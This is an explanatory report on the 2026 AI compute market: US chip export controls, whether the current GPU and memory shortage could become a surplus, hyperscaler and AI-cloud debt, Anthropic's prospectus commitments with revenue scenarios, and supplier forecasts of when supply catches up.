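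Supporters of the controls reply that China would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway, since it also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars, which never faced comparable controls. Beijing's behaviour supports this argument. ITIF itself points out that in September 2025, soon after the United States had allowed sales of the weaker H20, China told its companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and Beijing did much the same with the H200. So lifting the controls might win Nvidia few lasting customers. But the controls could have strengthened Beijing's wish to be self-sufficient, and nobody can know how fast Huawei would have grown without them.

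The shortage also weakens the argument about lost revenue. Kress says other customers will buy the chips that Nvidia can't sell to data centres serving China, so the rule costs Nvidia little for now. The loss would be larger if Nvidia had chips to spare, or if customers who had switched to Huawei never came back.

Part of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve. Sullivan and Feldman argue, according to Brookings, that the right policy depends on whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is near. If it is, a lead of even a year or two could be decisive, which favours strict controls even if they speed up China's chip industry. If progress levels off, China will have time to catch up anyway, and keeping its companies dependent on American technology may be worth more than a temporary lead.

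## Whether the shortage could turn into a surplus

A shortage can turn into a surplus because high prices lead many companies to order capacity at once, and most of it arrives together a few years later. By late 2026 the industry had ordered enough to make this a real risk, though the chip suppliers who gave dates did not expect the shortage to ease before 2028.

### How a shortage leads to a surplus

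Suppose customers want 130,000 accelerators and the industry has 100,000. Rents rise, and customers order the missing 30,000. Nobody knows which supplier will deliver first, so each customer places the same order with two suppliers and plans to cancel with the slower one. The suppliers receive orders for 60,000. If they treat every order as real and expand to match, the industry will have 160,000 accelerators two years later. Unless demand has grown, 30,000 of them will have no customer, and the cancellations will come just as the new capacity opens.

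Orders can also fall while use is still growing. A company whose needs rise from 100 units of computing to 200, and then to 300, buys 100 units each year. If its needs rise only to 250 in the second year, it buys 50 units that year, so its supplier's sales halve even though its use has grown by a quarter.

In a surplus, GPU rental prices can fall a long way. Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, compares GPUs to airlines because both cost little to run once the equipment is bought. "The moment you have overcapacity, pricing goes into freefall," he said, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. A B300 needs about 2.5 kW of site power, so its electricity costs around 15 cents an hour at $60 per megawatt-hour, or 50 cents at the $200 that on-site gas power can cost. In late November the same chip rented for $10.85 an hour. The owner of an idle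 B300 would still gain by renting it out for a tenth of that, though recovering the purchase price would take far longer.

Memory makers went through a cycle like this a few years ago. Phone and computer makers built up stocks of chips during the pandemic, then cut their orders when their own sales fell. SK Hynix made an operating profit of about 7 trillion won in 2022, but TechRadar puts its 2023 loss at 7.73 trillion won. Micron's annual revenue fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion. Producers cut output and investment, prices recovered, and SK Hynix made a record profit of 23.5 trillion won in 2024. The surplus was short, but the cuts left the industry with less new capacity when demand from AI took off.

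### Spending, cash and debt

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That is about four years of spending at the 2026 pace. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and some of the leases run for 30 years, so the total overstates how much capacity will arrive soon.

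S&P Global expects the United States and Canada to add about 20 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from about 8 GW in 2026, according to Mint's *Going to be nuts! Elon Musk warns of massive AI cash crunch* (2026). Filling 20 GW would take eight to ten million B300 chips. That is nearly as many as the world's memory supply could support in a year at the late-2025 rate. Not all of this capacity is for AI, and memory output has grown since then, but the first surplus could still be in buildings, while chips remain short.

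The build-out has pushed free cash flow below zero at Alphabet and Meta, which means their capital spending now exceeds the cash their operations generate. They have to use their savings or raise money to keep building at this pace. Both have large advertising businesses and could choose to spend less.

Specialist AI clouds have fewer options. Fakti.bg reported that CoreWeave planned to invest $37–39 billion in 2026 and had interest costs of $846 million in the third quarter. Net debt at IREN, a smaller rival, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion. Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, wrote in November that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15%, which means investors see a substantial risk that the company won't repay them.

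Debt would make a surplus worse. An owner with interest to pay will accept a low rent rather than leave machines idle. If the owner goes bankrupt, someone else can buy the machines cheaply and rent them out for even less.

Before that point, though, expensive debt could prolong the shortage by stopping companies from building. Shetti and Basil reported that Anthropic had warned investors its contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if its suppliers lose their financing. Musk expects a severe shortage of cash in 2027. He argues that even a few months' delay between paying for machines and earning money from them would tie up hundreds of billions of dollars across the industry.

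### Several suppliers, the same few customers

Altman warned in November that several chipmakers might be counting on the same orders. If a developer has room for 10 GW of chips and four chipmakers each expect to sell it 4 GW, then 6 GW of the 16 GW they plan to sell has no buyer.

A few weeks earlier, Altman had described the market as "very supply constrained", according to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. He was describing the current supply of chips, which is compatible with his later warning about factories that have yet to open. That warning is more credible because overbuilding would make chips cheaper for OpenAI, so Altman had little reason to discourage it. He may also have been preparing suppliers for smaller orders than they hoped for.

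OpenAI's revenue gives suppliers some reason to worry. The German article *OpenAI sorgt für Unruhe bei Aktien von Intel, Marvell, Micron, Arm* reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was just under $50 billion at the end of September, about $20 billion less than earlier media reports had suggested. Shares in several chipmakers fell by 3–7%. Part of the gap came from different ways of counting revenue, and OpenAI expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. But it plans to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030, which is 15 times its annualised revenue in September.

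Suppliers are also paying for some of this demand themselves. Fakti.bg cites estimates that AI companies backed by Nvidia could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year. When Anthropic sold shares in November, $26 billion of the money it raised came from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a customer does badly, a supplier that owns shares in it loses sales, and the shares lose value. Yeni Şafak reported that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

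### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus shows how firm one large customer's orders are. Tom's Hardware added up the contracts in the October version and got $782–807 billion, while MarketWatch got up to $807 billion. Reuters had reported $518 billion in September, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that this figure came from an earlier, confidential prospectus and is not comparable with the later totals.

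These totals combine very different commitments. Some are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes a minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity. Others let Anthropic cancel, or require it to pay only for what the supplier delivers.

| Supplier | Amount | What Anthropic has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPU systems) | about $161.2 billion | All of it, unless there is a default |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | A minimum, regardless of use |
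| Amazon | at least $110 billion | A minimum, regardless of use |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | A minimum, except for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Only for capacity delivered and accepted |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | $34.9 billion depends on Lambda securing a site |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Can cancel from early 2027 |
| Google and other TPU suppliers, 2028–31 | $125–150 billion | Depends on the capacity made available |
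| AMD | more than $20 billion | No fixed sum |

Anthropic therefore owes Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $431 billion even if it leaves the machines idle. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted only $31 billion of the Microsoft contract as payable regardless of use, which would lower the total to about $417 billion. Either total is just over half of the roughly $800 billion.

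In November Anthropic disclosed that, as of September 30th, it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, including $70 billion within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total rose to $900.9 billion in the final prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

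The company's total is larger even though it leaves out the AMD contract and the $125–150 billion for TPUs, which have no fixed price (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). The other contracts in the table come to $637 billion, so Anthropic must have roughly $250 billion of commitments that outsiders could not count in October. In all, its plans exceed $1 trillion.

SpaceX supplies the largest block of capacity that Anthropic can give up. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice after minimum periods that end in January and March 2027. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported on November 30th that Anthropic was handing back chips just as SpaceX cut its rents. This could be an early sign of weaker demand. Anthropic may also be replacing expensive machines on short-term contracts with cheaper ones on long contracts, which would free up capacity for others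 without reducing its own use.

Suppliers can also fail to meet their contracts. Lambda missed a lease deadline, so Anthropic may end the $34.9 billion part of their deal. Patience writes that Nscale has yet to find financing for its deal with Anthropic. If these deals fall through, Anthropic won't get the machines or have to pay for them.

### If revenue grows more slowly than planned

A developer with fixed contracts loses sales if capacity arrives late and pays for idle machines if customers come later than expected, as Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) explains. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slow growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, because most of its revenue depends on use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

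We can estimate how large the effect might be in 2028. Anthropic is aiming for revenue of $190–200 billion that year, according to PYMNTS. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver in full, including about $37 billion for SpaceX. In the table, we assume that sales, marketing and payments to partners still take 19% of revenue, as they did in the first half of 2026.

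| Revenue in 2028 | After sales costs and partners | After $103 billion of computing | If the SpaceX contract has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| $195 billion, as planned | $158 billion | $55 billion | $92 billion |
| $136 billion, 30% less | $111 billion | $8 billion | $45 billion |
| $97 billion, half as much | $79 billion | –$24 billion | $13 billion |

If revenue were 30% below plan, the amount left after paying for computing would fall by about 85%, because the computing bill would stay the same. Cancelling the SpaceX contract would help a great deal, but Anthropic would have to see the shortfall early enough to give notice. The amount actually left would be lower in every row, since Anthropic also has to pay its staff, interest and the suppliers in its other contracts.

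Anthropic is in much less danger over the next year. The $70 billion due by September 2027 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace, so the company still needs to grow. If revenue grew 10% a quarter, it would total about $87 billion over the four quarters. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) calculates that it would total about $200 billion if growth stayed at 47%. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in September, plus the money it raised in November, come to about $239 billion, enough to cover bills of $70 billion a year for more than three years.

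If Anthropic did default, Broadcom would bear part of the loss. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are providing $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that after a default, Broadcom would pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price. For example, if Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion. The lenders would recover $29 billion in total and lose the other $11 billion.

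Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under this guarantee, and up to $29 billion under an earlier one. It would be most likely to have to pay during a surplus, when used chips sell for the least. TPUs may also be harder than Nvidia's GPUs to lease to another customer, because fewer companies have software that runs on TPUs.

A developer with spare machines would probably try to use them long before it defaulted. It has to pay for them anyway, so it could cut token prices, raise usage limits or give researchers more capacity. Subscribers might therefore notice a surplus before any GPUs sat idle. Research could use a lot of machines, but it wouldn't bring in revenue in time to pay that year's rent.

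### When suppliers expect to catch up

Advance sales are one reason to expect a longer shortage. Besides the memory makers' contracts, Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centres, says its products are sold out for the next five years, according to The Next Web. Order books could also be full because customers are ordering more than they need, but SK Hynix's contracts include deposits, which makes its orders stronger evidence of real demand.

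Complaints from people who use AI are harder to explain by over-ordering. In a Futurum survey in November, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of these companies may only have used up the allowance on a cheap plan, but they were all trying to use more than their limits allowed.

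Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia argued in April that demand was high because people were using AI, regardless of the stock market. He thinks demand depends on how many agents companies decide to run and isn't limited by the number of people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026). That explains how use could keep growing very fast, but each additional agent may not earn enough to pay for its computing.

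The forecasts differ by several years. Tunguz's *what if we run out of capacity* quotes the one Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave in February.

| Source | Date | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | February 2026 | "No relief until 2028" | Sells CPUs and factory capacity |
| Amazon | Spring 2026 | Customers had already reserved many of the Trainium4 chips due in 2027 | Sells chips and cloud capacity |
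| Microsoft | April 2026 | Short until at least the end of 2026 | Has to justify its spending |
| IEA | 2026 | HBM short until at least the end of 2027 | Sells neither chips nor computing |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | Demand above supply through 2030 | Is negotiating long contracts |

SK Hynix's forecast deserves the least weight, because it extends furthest into the future and the company gains if customers believe it. The IEA has no such incentive, and its date is consistent with the two to three years it takes to build a chip factory. Microsoft has so far been too optimistic about when the shortage would end.

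MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, argues that the shortage is temporary and that companies will build more than customers can pay for, as they did with railways and internet networks. He expects the resulting contraction to be large enough to cause a recession. He has no commercial interest in selling chips, but the comparison with railways gives little indication of when a surplus would arrive, and an investor who acted on his forecast several years too early could lose as much as one who ignored it.

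A general surplus before 2028 looks unlikely unless revenue stalls at the largest developers. Memory makers have committed most of their output, little new factory capacity can open before then, and the main buyers have the cash to pay. The risk of a surplus is higher from 2028, when several new factories should be running and Anthropic's largest contracts will be close to their full cost. By then the industry will need far more revenue than it has now just to keep its existing machines busy.

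### Idle machines during a shortage

Some machines can sit idle while the industry as a whole is short of computing capacity. This happened with Nadella's chips, which had no powered buildings to go in. It can also happen with reserved capacity. A company that rents 10,000 GPUs for three years may use only 7,000 in a quiet month, and its contract may not let it sublet the rest.

Old chips can fall idle when power is scarce, because new ones earn more per kilowatt. Suppose an old chip needs 1 kW of site power and earns $1.50 an hour, while a new one needs 2.5 kW and earns $10. The new chip earns $4 an hour per kilowatt, against $1.50 for the old one. An owner short of power would unplug the old chips as new ones arrived, even though the old ones still earned far more than their electricity cost. Used chips would then pile up in storage while customers waited for the latest model. Another owner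 with spare power could buy the old chips and run them.

This had not happened on a large scale by autumn 2026. On-demand providers still had 90% of their A100s in use in September, so there was enough power for many old machines.

Policy can also create a local surplus. Data centres in South-East Asia that rent to Chinese companies may have to find other customers once November's export rule applies to them in full. Parekh expects that China's loss of access will leave more chips for American developers in the short term. That would ease the American shortage a little but worsen China's.

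A general surplus would lower rents for old and new chips, in small and large blocks, at about the same time. But in the last week of November, the B300 became cheaper to rent while the older B200 became more expensive.
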